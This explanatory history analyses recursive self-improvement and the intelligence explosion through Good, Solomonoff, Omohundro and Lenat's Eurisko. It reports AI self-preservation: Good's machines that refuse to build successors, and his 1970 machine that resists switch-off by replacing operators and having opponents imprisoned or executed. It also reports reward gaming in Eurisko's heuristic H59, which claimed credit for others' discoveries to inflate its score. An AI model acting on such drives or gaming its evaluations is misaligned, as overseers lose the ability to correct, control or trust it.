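# Recursive self-improvement as a feedback process, before and after it was called an AI drive

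## Two explanations of why a machine would keep getting better

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements make it better at further improving itself or a successor. The term nearly always refers to artificial intelligence. Designing computer systems takes intelligence, so a sufficiently capable machine could do some of the design work, and one that did it well enough could produce a better designer than itself. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would bring about what he called an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine intelligence that would leave human intelligence far behind.

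Modest versions of this loop already exist. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a mathematical study from Oxford University, lists AI systems that found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and helped write the code of newer AI systems. Whether such a loop could grow into an explosion depends on how the process runs once machine effort goes into making better machines, and on why machine effort goes into that work at all. These two questions are easy to confuse.

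The *feedback reading* describes how self-improvement proceeds. Its course depends on how much each gain helps to produce the next, whoever starts the process. The *drive reading* explains where the effort comes from. A goal-directed AI will pursue self-improvement because greater ability serves its goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the drive reading its best-known form, arguing that almost all AIs would have a drive to improve themselves (Omohundro 2008).

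### Improving oneself and building a successor

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, requires that a recursively self-improving system get better at getting better. Engineering a faster type of memory would meet that standard, but buying more memory would not. After several rounds of rewriting, most of the original code could be gone, making it unclear what "self" refers to. To avoid this problem, Yampolskiy describes the system as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

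He also separates direct self-improvement, in which the system makes all the modifications, from indirect self-improvement, in which humans or other AI systems share the work. He excludes human programmers who use steadily better software tools, because the programmers themselves don't change. Ord's definition is much wider. It includes an AI that edits its own files, an AI that builds an entirely new system, cases where humans still do almost all of the work, and cases where the gains quickly taper off. The wider definition is more useful for a history, since a narrow one would exclude most of what AI developers do.

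Whether an AI rewrites its own code or builds a new system hardly affects the growth of ability, but it matters a good deal for motive. An AI that edits itself risks changing its goals by accident, which would be a bad outcome by the standard of its present goals. An AI that builds a successor runs the same risk, and the successor, as a separate system, could also compete with it. In *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of Good's argument, Chalmers (2010) allows that AIs more intelligent than any human might decline to create successors because they realise that doing so is not in their interests.

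### Positive feedback and returns to improvement

Positive feedback occurs when an increase in some quantity causes a further increase in the same quantity. Ord uses the example of a microphone near a loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a sound from the speaker, the speaker plays it back louder, and the cycle repeats. If the microphone were 30 metres away, the volume would step up about every tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to travel from the speaker to the microphone.

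How fast and how far a process with positive feedback goes depends on the *returns to improvement*, meaning how much further improvement a given gain in ability makes possible. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, calls them "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and treats them as the key issue in Good's thesis. Chalmers identifies much the same thing as the crucial assumption and calls it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In support, he argues that a fairly small difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. This is a single case, and it is weak evidence about whether a tenth improvement would come as easily as the first.

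A small formula makes the possibilities easier to compare:

dI/dt = u · c · I^p

Here I is the machine's ability to improve AI, and dI/dt is how fast that ability rises. The constant c sets the basic rate. The exponent p represents the returns, so a larger p means that each gain in ability speeds up the next one more. The factor u is the share of machine effort that goes into improvement, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). With u = 1, this is the equation that Ord takes from economists' growth models, with different letters. Ord's equation has no u; this reference adds it to compare authors, many of whom write about one part of the formula and take the rest for granted.

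If ability starts at 1, c is 0.1 a year, and all machine effort goes into improvement (u = 1), then ability grows by 10% a year at first, whatever the value of p. Its later growth depends on p.

| Returns | Ability after 10 years | After 15 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 2.25 | about 3.1 | 4 |
| p = 1 | about 2.7 | about 4.5 | about 7.4 |
| p = 1.5 | 4 | 16 | the formula diverges |

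With p = 1, ability grows exponentially, at a constant 10% a year. With p = 0.5, there is still positive feedback, since a machine of ability 4 adds twice as much ability each year as a machine of ability 1. But it grows by only 5% a year, half the rate at ability 1. With p = 1.5, a machine of ability 4 grows by 20% a year, and the rate keeps climbing.

For p = 1.5 the solution is I = 1/(1 − 0.05t)², where t is the time in years. At t = 20 the bracket is zero, so the formula divides by zero. This means that the model has broken down, not that ability becomes infinite. At some point before year 20, something the formula leaves out must start to control the real process. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity. He compares the case with physics, where a singularity in a model often indicates where new, unmodelled behaviour must begin.

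The formula leaves out the time each round takes. It assumes that every tiny gain immediately contributes to further improvement, but designing and training an AI system can take months. If the improvements in the p = 1.5 case instead arrive all at once at the end of each year, ability at year 20 is about 53, which is large but finite. Ord proves that as long as the time for one round never falls below some minimum, ability cannot become infinite by any fixed date, however strong the returns. So p greater than 1 means that growth accelerates over some period, which can be true even if the acceleration later stops.

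The formula also overstates improvement when returns are poor. With p = 0.5, ability rises more and more slowly in percentage terms but never stops rising, whereas actual improvement may well stop. Chalmers describes a sequence in which a 10% increase in intelligence yields a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these gains never raise intelligence more than about 21% above the starting point. Yampolskiy gives a more everyday example, a program that makes other programs run faster and is then given its own code as input. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the next 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. No fixed positive value of p reproduces either case. A person could therefore accept that better machines make better designers and still expect the process to end quickly.

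Another difficulty with p is that its value depends on how ability is measured, so a statement about returns means little unless it specifies the measure. If ability grows exponentially on one scale, its logarithm grows linearly, so the same history has p = 1 on the original scale and p = 0 on the logarithmic one. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in Elo ratings (the standard measure of playing strength) and exponential in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

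### Where the effort comes from

All of this assumes u = 1. If u is zero, ability stays at 1 whatever the value of p. If u stays at one half, every path in the table takes twice as long, and the p = 1.5 case diverges at year 40. A constant positive u therefore affects the speed of the process but not the shape of its curve.

Several things could make u greater than zero. The simplest is a human instruction, as when an engineer tells an AI system to find a cheaper way of training the next model, and it does so. Companies already give instructions like this. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, says that developers use AI systems to write code, analyse research papers and generate training data. Programmers can also build a program that rewrites its own code as part of its ordinary operation. Such a program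 improves itself because it was built to, just as a thermostat switches on the heating.

The remaining source is the machine's own goals, and the drive reading depends on them. That reading requires a *goal-directed agent*, which Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes as a system that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The goal need not concern intelligence and could be winning at chess. But an agent that learns faster or computes more efficiently will do better at its goal from then on, so a lasting improvement is very valuable to it. An agent that can recognize this has a reason to seek the improvement without being told to.

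On this argument, self-improvement would be a *convergent instrumental goal*, a subgoal that is useful for almost any final goal. Acquiring resources is the usual example. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a philosophical paper on the motives of advanced AI, Bostrom (2012) puts cognitive enhancement in this class, with exceptions. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own, and an agent might prefer less intelligence where having more uses time or storage. Convergence is a claim about a wide range of goals and situations, so one cannot infer from it what a particular AI will do.

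Bostrom also objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower can sometimes resist. He points out that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although most have good instrumental reasons to do it. The objection is fair, so "drive" in the phrase "drive reading" should mean only that the agent has a reason, given its goals, and acts on it.

The source of the effort, u, matters in practice even if the growth curve is the same. Humans who supply the instruction can withdraw it, which returns u to zero. But if u depends on the machine's own goals, the machine has a reason to continue after its makers change their minds. The drive explanation adds this reason to the feedback explanation, where no value of p or c could supply it.

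### Each explanation can fail without the other

The feedback reading is about p and c, while the drive reading is about who or what makes u greater than zero. Neither implies the other, but both can be true, since an AI might want to improve itself and also find that each improvement makes the next one easier.

An AI that places great value on becoming more intelligent would keep trying but improve little if returns ran out, as they did for the self-applied program. If returns were strong, the ability of a machine with no wish to improve could still climb steeply, provided that people kept telling it to work on its successor. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique of the idea of an intelligence explosion, assumes that any such hypothesis has three components, none of which concerns what a machine wants: a quantity, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting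 discontinuity in human history.

Chalmers comes close to this division in his summary of what an explosion requires, "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation". Self-amplification concerns returns. Manifestation means that systems use their capacity to create better systems, and it fails if they have no motivation to do so or if circumstances prevent them. Correlation, which has no counterpart in the formula, means that the ability which feeds on itself brings other important abilities along with it, so that a machine which keeps getting better at programming also gets better at, say, science. Without correlation, the formula's I could rise a long way without mattering much.

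Chalmers thinks motivation is the most likely point of failure, ahead of diminishing returns, but this doesn't mean that an explosion needs an ambitious machine. His motivational obstacles include reluctant humans and active prevention by governments, as well as disinclined AIs. An AI's indifference would keep u at zero only if humans also declined to set it to work, so for anyone who doubts that AIs will have drives, the human decision is what matters.

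p and u are harder to separate when u changes over time. Developers may hand over more of the work as their machines improve, and a goal-directed agent may find self-improvement a better use of its time as it gets better at it. Suppose u rises in proportion to the square root of ability. With p = 0.75, which on its own would give slower than exponential growth, ability then grows as if p were 1.25 until u reaches its maximum of 1. Ord describes a comparable phase, in which the growth rate climbs as AI takes over from human researchers and then settles at a faster level. An observer could not tell from the rising curve alone whether improvement was getting easier or machines were doing more of it.

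## Good's machine is asked to design a better one, 1951 to 1985

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good cites three of his own earlier texts, from 1951, 1959 and 1962, for the idea of an intelligence explosion. The 1951 text doesn't contain the idea. In the other two, people set the machine to work, a point the 1965 paper leaves less clear. When Good wrote about what a machine might want, he was often dealing with the difficulty that a machine with wishes of its own might refuse to design its replacement.

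### From a threshold to an explosion

Good (1951), in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, reviewed a book of lectures on calculating machines by the physicist Douglas Hartree. Good noted that Hartree had an open mind on whether machines would ever "think for themselves", which Good took to mean handling symbols in a useful but unpredictable way. If future machines could do this, he thought, existing ones presumably could too, given a suitable program and some random numbers in the store. He thought a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to being his superior when it "could do its own programming", and that such a machine might become "a modern oracle".

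Good did not go on to suggest that the machine would use its skill to become a better programmer, or that it would build a successor. He later counted the review as a source, perhaps because a program that can write programs is an obvious place for a loop of self-improvement to start.

Alan Turing went further in the same year. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the dangers of AI, quotes his view that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Turing also expected machines to take control at some stage. In this passage, he does not base either prediction on machines designing better machines.

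Good described a machine designing a better one in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958. Most of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) concerns the perceptron, an early artificial neural network devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, and the idea appears only on the last page. Once a good enough machine existed, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could be "put to work" on designing a better one. Good thought that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He predicted that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and that people would no longer have to work.

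The phrase "put to work" implies that someone else gives the machine its task. Good wrote that the outcome could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". In his account, this aim determines whether the explosion turns out well, but he did not use it to explain why the machine designs a better one.

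Earlier in the lecture, Good gave a more detailed account of how a machine might improve itself. He defined learning as a change to a procedure, based on experience, that tends to make the procedure better at achieving some aim. The method for making such changes is itself a procedure, of type II, and a system that improves this method is doing type II learning. The types continue upwards without limit. This is close to Yampolskiy's later requirement that a recursively self-improving system get better at getting better.

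He also imagined an automaton that sorts its experiences into classes. If it could tell when it had found a better classification, it could "reward" itself by strengthening the procedure that had succeeded, and so improve without giving any outward response. He compared this to a child's pleasure in understanding. This internal source of improvement is an exception in Good's early texts, but he did not connect it with the explosion, and he thought recognizing improvements was hard. Statistical methods could measure how well a set of points separated into clusters, but there was no such test for more general experiences.

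The computer scientist Marvin Minsky named the same requirement in September 1966, in a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. To improve itself substantially, a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving and some ability to recognise an improvement. Minsky saw no inherent reason why a machine could not have both, although programs at the time could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, he wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". He was unsure whether people could keep control of the machines. His conditions concern only a program's ability to improve itself. He took it for granted that a program with a model of its own workings would apply its problem-solving to itself.

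In the 1959 lecture, Good also discussed takeoff, the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was somewhere near a "critical size". If so, there would be only a very short period between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the same term in 1949 lectures, which lukeprog quotes. Von Neumann said that below a critical size, automata that build other automata can build only simpler ones. Above it, the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself. Von Neumann's claim is about feedback, because it distinguishes a process that dies out from one that grows. Good's critical size was the point at which a machine becomes useful, and a machine could pass it without being able to design a better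 one.

Because Good expected the transition to be short, he considered it especially important to simulate artificial intelligence on general-purpose computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, within a factor of 1.5, or about 13 to 30 years.

### The argument of 1965 and what it assumes

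The argument in its best-known form takes up only two sentences of the 1965 paper. Good wrote it as continuous prose, but it has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
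4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

The first step is a definition, and the second is hard to dispute. The third does not follow as directly as it seems to. A machine that surpasses people at designing machines can design better machines than people can, but not necessarily one better than itself. However, if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine about as well as they could, a much better designer should be able to improve on it, as long as a better design exists.

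The fourth step requires much more, because the process repeats only if each better machine is also a better designer and the gains do not shrink too quickly. In the shrinking sequence from Chalmers, every machine designs a better machine, as the third step requires, yet the total gain stays small. Good's "unquestionably" therefore depends on an unstated premise that the returns to improvement do not run out. He also did not say how long each round would take. If every new design took ten years to build and test, the same argument would describe a gradual change.

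Good had been more cautious three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), an essay for a collection of scientists' speculations. He suggested that the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build one to match a baby at many times the expense, and one to match the baby Newton with "a further small percentage increase in cost". They could educate this machine, explain how it was built, and "ask it to design" a bigger and much cheaper one. An "explosive development in science" would follow, "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Medicine would advance enormously from one month to the next, and human scientists might become less important.

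But Good also allowed in this essay that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case machines would be extremely useful for retrieving information and for translation, but their music and poetry would mostly seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. The main hope of an explosion in the sciences and arts would then lie in specially bred men and women. Good thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling. In a note he raised the possibility that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might have insuperable problems of organisation and become "mentally unbalanced", much as businesses and countries can grow too large. This might explain why people in general are not much more intelligent, though he preferred other explanations, such as the limit on the size of head that a human body can carry.

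An editor of the collection added a further doubt in brackets at the end, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even an excellent machine would make little progress on them for many years. The editor's example, psychical research, was a poor one, but the objection is serious. A machine can be a far better scientist than any human and still advance slowly if the problems get harder faster than the scientist gets better. Good's bet against a ceiling doesn't resolve this, because progress could become very slow without reaching a fixed limit.

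The 1965 argument has another gap, between "could" in the third step and "would" in the fourth. A machine that could design better machines will not necessarily do so, and Good does not say in these two sentences who would set it to work. He saw the problem, and in the next paragraph of the paper he considered a machine that is able to design its successor but refuses.

### The machine that wants to keep its job

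Good mentioned a science fiction story, without naming it, in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to be put out of a job. He replied that this difficulty could be overcome even if machines can be egotistical, because the machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment".

Good had already raised the problem in 1962, without the story, when he wrote that a selfish machine "might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one". He suggested that people could get round this by letting the machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger.

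The reply removes the machine's reason to object. A successor would be a separate machine that took over the work and made the old one redundant, but a machine that improves bit by bit has no rival and keeps its job. In the 1962 version, people need only *permit* the improvement, which suggests that a selfish machine would go ahead once allowed. This is the nearest Good came to the drive reading, but he was looking for a way round the reluctance of one peculiar kind of machine. He did not claim that machines in general, whatever their goals, would want to improve.

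How good the reply is depends on what the machine selfishly wants to preserve. A machine that wants to keep its position could accept any number of upgrades, but one that wants to remain as it is has less reason to, since a machine that has changed "out of all recognition" has arguably been replaced gradually. A machine that wants its present aims to survive also has less reason to accept upgrades, because new equipment might alter those aims.

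Good's two examples, becoming larger and acquiring new equipment, raise a further difficulty because both add hardware. Adding hardware makes a machine more capable only if a bigger artificial brain works better than a smaller one, and Good's note about the organisation of very large brains gives a reason to doubt that this continues indefinitely. So his answer to the problem of motive relies on the assumption that adding hardware keeps helping. If size stopped helping, the selfish machine would have to redesign itself more deeply, and Good does not explain in his reply why it would be willing to do that.

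Good could also have avoided the problem by supposing a machine with different wishes, as he did elsewhere. In the 1962 essay he wrote that machines, properly "motivated", could make useful political and economic suggestions. To the objection that a machine cannot be motivated because it feels no pleasure or pain, he answered that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all. In a playful passage, he also gave machines some initiative. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed, the machines might meet at a summit conference and would presumably decide to join into a single machine. He called this a possible route to world government and added, "Oracles of the world unite!"

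In 1965 Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This proviso limits only the claim that people will not need to invent anything else. The intelligence explosion could happen whether or not the machine was docile.

By 1970 Good was treating a machine's wishes as a danger in their own right. In a passage from that year that lukeprog quotes, Good considered the suggestion that people could switch off the power. He thought the machine might prevent this by recommending who should operate it, then replacing the operators with robots, and eventually having its opponents imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people must keep an eye on the "motivation" of the machines, as they should with politicians. The machine in this passage protects itself without being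 told to, but it already has superior intelligence, and Good was not explaining how it acquired it.

Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) is the first work in the timeline to combine the two ideas. In it, a program that spreads between computers finds new ways to improve its own intelligence and also comes to seek self-preservation and resources. lukeprog lists the novel as an early case of convergent instrumental goals, but a story about one program gives no reason to expect the same of programs with other goals.

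Motives were therefore present in this literature from at least 1959, before Omohundro wrote about them. Good's texts do not include the general claim that an AI will seek to improve because greater ability serves almost any goal it might have. In his account of the explosion, people supply the effort, and the machine's wishes can help or hinder them.

### Why people would pay for the machine

Good gave people an economic reason to start the process. B. V. Bowden, a university administrator, had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that, if one could be built, an ultraintelligent machine could be built "at double the cost".

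Good is claiming that returns are high near the human level, where doubling the expenditure would produce an enormous rise in ability. The claim resembles the 1962 remark about a baby Newton and Chalmers's later comparison of Turing with an average person. Good offered no calculation to support it. Even if it is correct, it concerns the price of the first ultraintelligent machine, and the tenth in the sequence could still be much harder to improve on than the first.

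To estimate the benefit, Good used a figure from C. F. Carter, who had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. An ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much. Good doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes" to build it, or 100 million pounds on Carter's figure. A megakeynes is a thousand million times a millikeynes, so if the machine's value is certain to be positive, even a one-in-a-thousand-million chance of success would repay the investment.

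Good wrote that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely but might also make it redundant. If the loss could be as large as the gain, the huge ratio no longer settles the decision, which depends on which outcome is more likely. Good still firmly favored building the machine. His paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and he thought it more likely than not that one would be built within the twentieth century.

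Good also expected success to attract more investment. Until the machine existed, he thought the best intellectual work would probably come from people and computers working closely together, and their achievements by about 1980 would encourage large grants for further development. Progress would therefore lead funders to support more work before any machine could design another.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

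In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff turned this kind of expectation into a calculation about the cost of computing power, which he expected to halve roughly every four years. Solomonoff was a physicist by training who had worked for decades on making machines reason from evidence. He does not mention Good in the paper.

He started with a machine that had roughly human ability to solve problems in a few fields. He recommended concentrating on mathematics and science, particularly computer science, because the copies people bought could then join human computer scientists in making computers cheaper. Cheaper computers would let the same money buy more copies.

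Let S be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with S = 1 at time zero, when it is still all human. (Solomonoff's own letter is c.) Let x be the amount of computing power that a dollar buys, also set to 1 at time zero, and let R be the rate of spending. The first equation says that the community grows by the amount of computing power that people buy:

dS/dt = R · x

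The second says that the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community:

d(ln x)/dt = A · S

He chose A = 0.1733 a year so that a community of size 1 halves the cost of computing every four years. When the machines match the human scientists, S is 2 and the halving takes two years. Eliminating x from the two equations leaves one for the community alone:

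dS/dt = R + A(S² − 1)/2

Once S is large, it grows at a rate roughly proportional to its square, which corresponds to p = 2 in the formula for machine ability. For any positive spending, S becomes infinite at a finite time. Solomonoff gives this time as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (The exact solutions are about a tenth of a year shorter.) Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore lengthens the time less than fivefold, because falling costs offset much of the cut.

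He used hardware prices to estimate dates. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million, so 10,000 such machines, his equivalent of the computer science community, would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold in forty years, to $100 million, which puts time zero at 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would buy a tenth of the community annually at the starting price, so R is 0.1 and the "infinity point" arrives about 11 years later, around 2036.

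These dates assume that the machines already have human-level ability by 2025, which cheap hardware does not guarantee. Solomonoff thought the most critical bottleneck was developing a general theory of problem solving. He expected this to take 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. Several more steps would still be needed before a machine could match a human.

He did not believe in the infinity and, as Ord later did, took it as a sign that the equations were breaking down. He most doubted that costs would keep falling exponentially, because the fall had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For undiscovered technologies, there was only "a faith based on performance of the past". Still, he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

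In the equations, the hundredfold figure comes at almost the same moment as infinity. The table compares the R = 0.1 case with a version in which the machines do not speed up the fall in costs.

| Years after time zero | Community size, machines speed up cost reduction | Community size, cost halves every four years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 1.9 | about 1.8 |
| 8 | about 3.8 | about 2.7 |
| 10 | about 11.6 | about 3.7 |
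| 10.9 | over 100 | about 4.2 |

For the first five years the feedback makes hardly any difference. The community passes 100 times its original size only about six weeks before the infinity point. By then a dollar buys nearly 9,000 times as much computing power as it did at time zero, and the cost of that power is halving every two weeks. Each of Solomonoff's examples of past progress required new components and new ways to manufacture them, and the equations allow no time for this. A hundredfold expansion might still happen, but it could take much longer than 11 years.

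A constant A also means that the thirteenth halving of costs takes no more scientific work than the first. Good had left unstated the assumption that returns do not run out, but here it appears in the equation as the constant A. If A fell as the easier improvements were used up, the infinity could move far into the future or disappear.

In an afterword, Solomonoff suggested that enlarging a machine might bring even better returns than he had assumed. Two scientists working mostly independently are about twice as productive as one, but the parts of a large machine could share everything they knew in full detail. Multiplying a machine's capacity by n should therefore multiply its scientific output by much more than n. This meant he may have overestimated the machine capacity needed to match the community by a factor of at least 3 to 10. But his estimate of the 1985 cost of brain-equivalent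 hardware could have been 3 to 10 times too low, and he thought the two errors would partly cancel.

The calculation leaves out the machines' goals. Solomonoff came nearest to the subject when he discussed machines that predict the effects of social policies. Some predictions come true because people believe them, so several different predictions might each be correct if published. He suggested giving the machine "ethical guidelines" for choosing among them. He worried most that people would misuse a century's worth of new technology if it arrived in a single year.

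He did call a machine that could usefully work on its own improvement "a critical point in AI development". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had tried and failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early attempt at an all-purpose reasoning program, to improve its own methods. But his growth equations do not require any machine to modify itself, only that machines be as good as human computer scientists and that people keep buying more of them.

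## Seed AI and other designs for programs that improve themselves

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had more success than Newell and Simon in getting a program to improve its own methods. He called the program Eurisko. Later designers disagreed about how much of itself a program should be able to change and how it could determine whether a change was an improvement.

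### Eurisko's rules about rules

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) traces the Eurisko program's design to the limits of AM, a 1976 program that explored elementary mathematics. AM represented each concept as a short piece of Lisp code and made new concepts by changing the code. For example, it could turn a test for "a set whose members are all sets" into a test for "a list whose members are all lists" by swapping one word for another. About 240 heuristics, or rules of thumb, guided it towards promising changes and interesting results. AM got as far as prime numbers and then stalled. Lenat thought this was because it could not find new heuristics for the new fields it reached, and Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* repeats this explanation.

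Eurisko stored heuristics in the same format as all other concepts, as records with labelled entries called slots. A heuristic that could examine and alter a mathematical concept could therefore do the same to another heuristic, or to itself. Each record also had a worth score from 0 to 1,000, which the program raised or lowered with experience.

One of Eurisko's rules recommends generalising anything with a long record of success. In one run, this rule selected a heuristic labelled H12, and Eurisko generalised it by changing AND to OR in the condition for when it might be relevant. Eurisko then considered H12 much more often but found it useful no more often than before, so it deleted the new version. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake and recorded how each performed. One that survived forbids changing AND to OR in the conditions of a heuristic. On a very small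 scale, this meets Yampolskiy's requirement for recursive self-improvement.

Eurisko had less success with its own Lisp code. It found that a quick test of whether two things are identical could sometimes replace a slower test of whether they are equal, and it tried the swap in its own code. Most of these changes introduced bugs, though a few were improvements. Lenat had also let Eurisko change its main control loop, but those changes always caused bugs.

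### The fleet tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game, the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules, and the better-designed fleet usually wins. Each ship has about 50 design parameters with about 10 possible values each, which allows about 10⁵⁰ designs. Lenat entered the program's fleet in the 1981 national tournament, although nobody on the project had played the game or seen anyone play it.

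Lenat typed in 146 concepts and gave Eurisko a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. The program varied the fleet at random, simulated battles between the variants and looked for differences between winners and losers. It turned these differences into design rules, which narrowed the next round of variations. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* puts the total at about 10,000 battles. Lenat reports 1,300 hours of computing time, which would be about eight minutes a battle.

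The final fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about twenty big ships with one huge gun each. In a typical battle, Eurisko's fleet lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank about 5. By the fourth exchange, the enemy had one ship left and Eurisko's fleet had 46. The fleet won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a very different fleet of fast, unarmoured ships.

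Many of the program's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat acknowledged that these findings might have little relevance to real ships.

Lenat was also part of the process. Each morning he reviewed the night's results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. A contributor to the online discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* suspects that even 40% is too generous, because Lenat was promoting his software, and regards Eurisko as a tool for tedious simulations. On either view, this was what Yampolskiy calls indirect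 self-improvement, with a human doing much of the selecting.

The tournaments are also weak evidence of self-reinforcing improvement. There was some feedback within the game, since each design rule made the search for the next fleet more efficient. One general rule, to prefer solutions that are nearly but not quite extreme, was still useful in 1982 when many of the others were not. But getting better at designing fleets does not in itself make a program better at designing Eurisko. Chalmers links such abilities through his "correlation" condition, and the link is weak when the skill consists largely of knowing the loopholes in one rulebook.

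### Why the improvement ran down

In 1976, Lenat first tried to get heuristics to improve other heuristics, and the results were terrible "time after time". He eventually blamed the length of the code. A heuristic then consisted of an IF part and a THEN part, and many of these ran to more than a page of Lisp. Almost any change to a long piece of code breaks it. AM had shown a milder form of the same problem as its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page.

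To remedy this, Lenat divided the code among many specialised slots, which reduced the average piece from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then produced useful heuristics much more often. But as a program builds more complicated concepts out of simpler ones, their definitions get longer again, so it needs new kinds of slot to keep them short. Lenat found that Eurisko needed about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it discovered. To keep going, it had to improve the language it used to describe its improvements, which happened only rarely.

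After about 500 hours of work in mathematics, Eurisko had considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 were interesting. Of these, 11 were valuable new heuristics and 7 were useful new kinds of slot. Lenat was disappointed that none of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Heuristics were the discoveries most likely to speed up later improvement, but he estimated that testing one took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic worked.

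Ken Haase, an MIT researcher who partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko, found a different weakness. His *Discovery Systems* (1987) describes discovery as a cycle in which new concepts are used to build further concepts. A program that can combine only the concepts it started with has a limited number of possible results, but if it can also combine its own results, the number grows exponentially with each cycle. The cycle stops when the program produces something it cannot use as input.

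Haase's example is the heuristic that led AM from sets to numbers. It detected that lists can be the same size without being equal, and converted every list into a standard list of the same length, made of identical tokens. Lenat called these standard lists "Numbers". But the heuristic worked with only a few predefined ways of grouping lists, and the tokens had no structure for it to work on, so AM could use it only once. Lenat's choice of name drew on an understanding of the result that AM lacked.

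In 1983 Lenat was still optimistic about Eurisko and wrote that his attempts were meeting with "more and more success". He later asked why learning programs don't "just keep on going and become generally intelligent". In *When Will Machines Learn?*, he answered that people learn mostly at the fringe of what they already know, so the more they know, the more and the faster they can learn. This is positive feedback with a very slow start, because a program that knows little has hardly any fringe to learn from, however well its heuristics fit together. Haase's explanation is more hopeful for a designer, since a better way of forming concepts could repair the cycle without a large store of knowledge.

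Outsiders could not test these explanations on the original program because Lenat did not share its code. In November 2023, after his death, a programmer found it in a public archive of Stanford files, as White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. A version that seveno4 published in *EURISKO* runs on a revived Lisp system. Anyone can now examine how the program worked, but running it will not reproduce the tournament result without Lenat's daily selections.

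### A rule that took the credit

Minsky wrote in 1966 that a self-improving program must be able to recognise an improvement. Eurisko used worth scores to do this, and one of its new heuristics, H59, soon reached a worth score of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see what it did so well. They eventually found that whenever another heuristic produced a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

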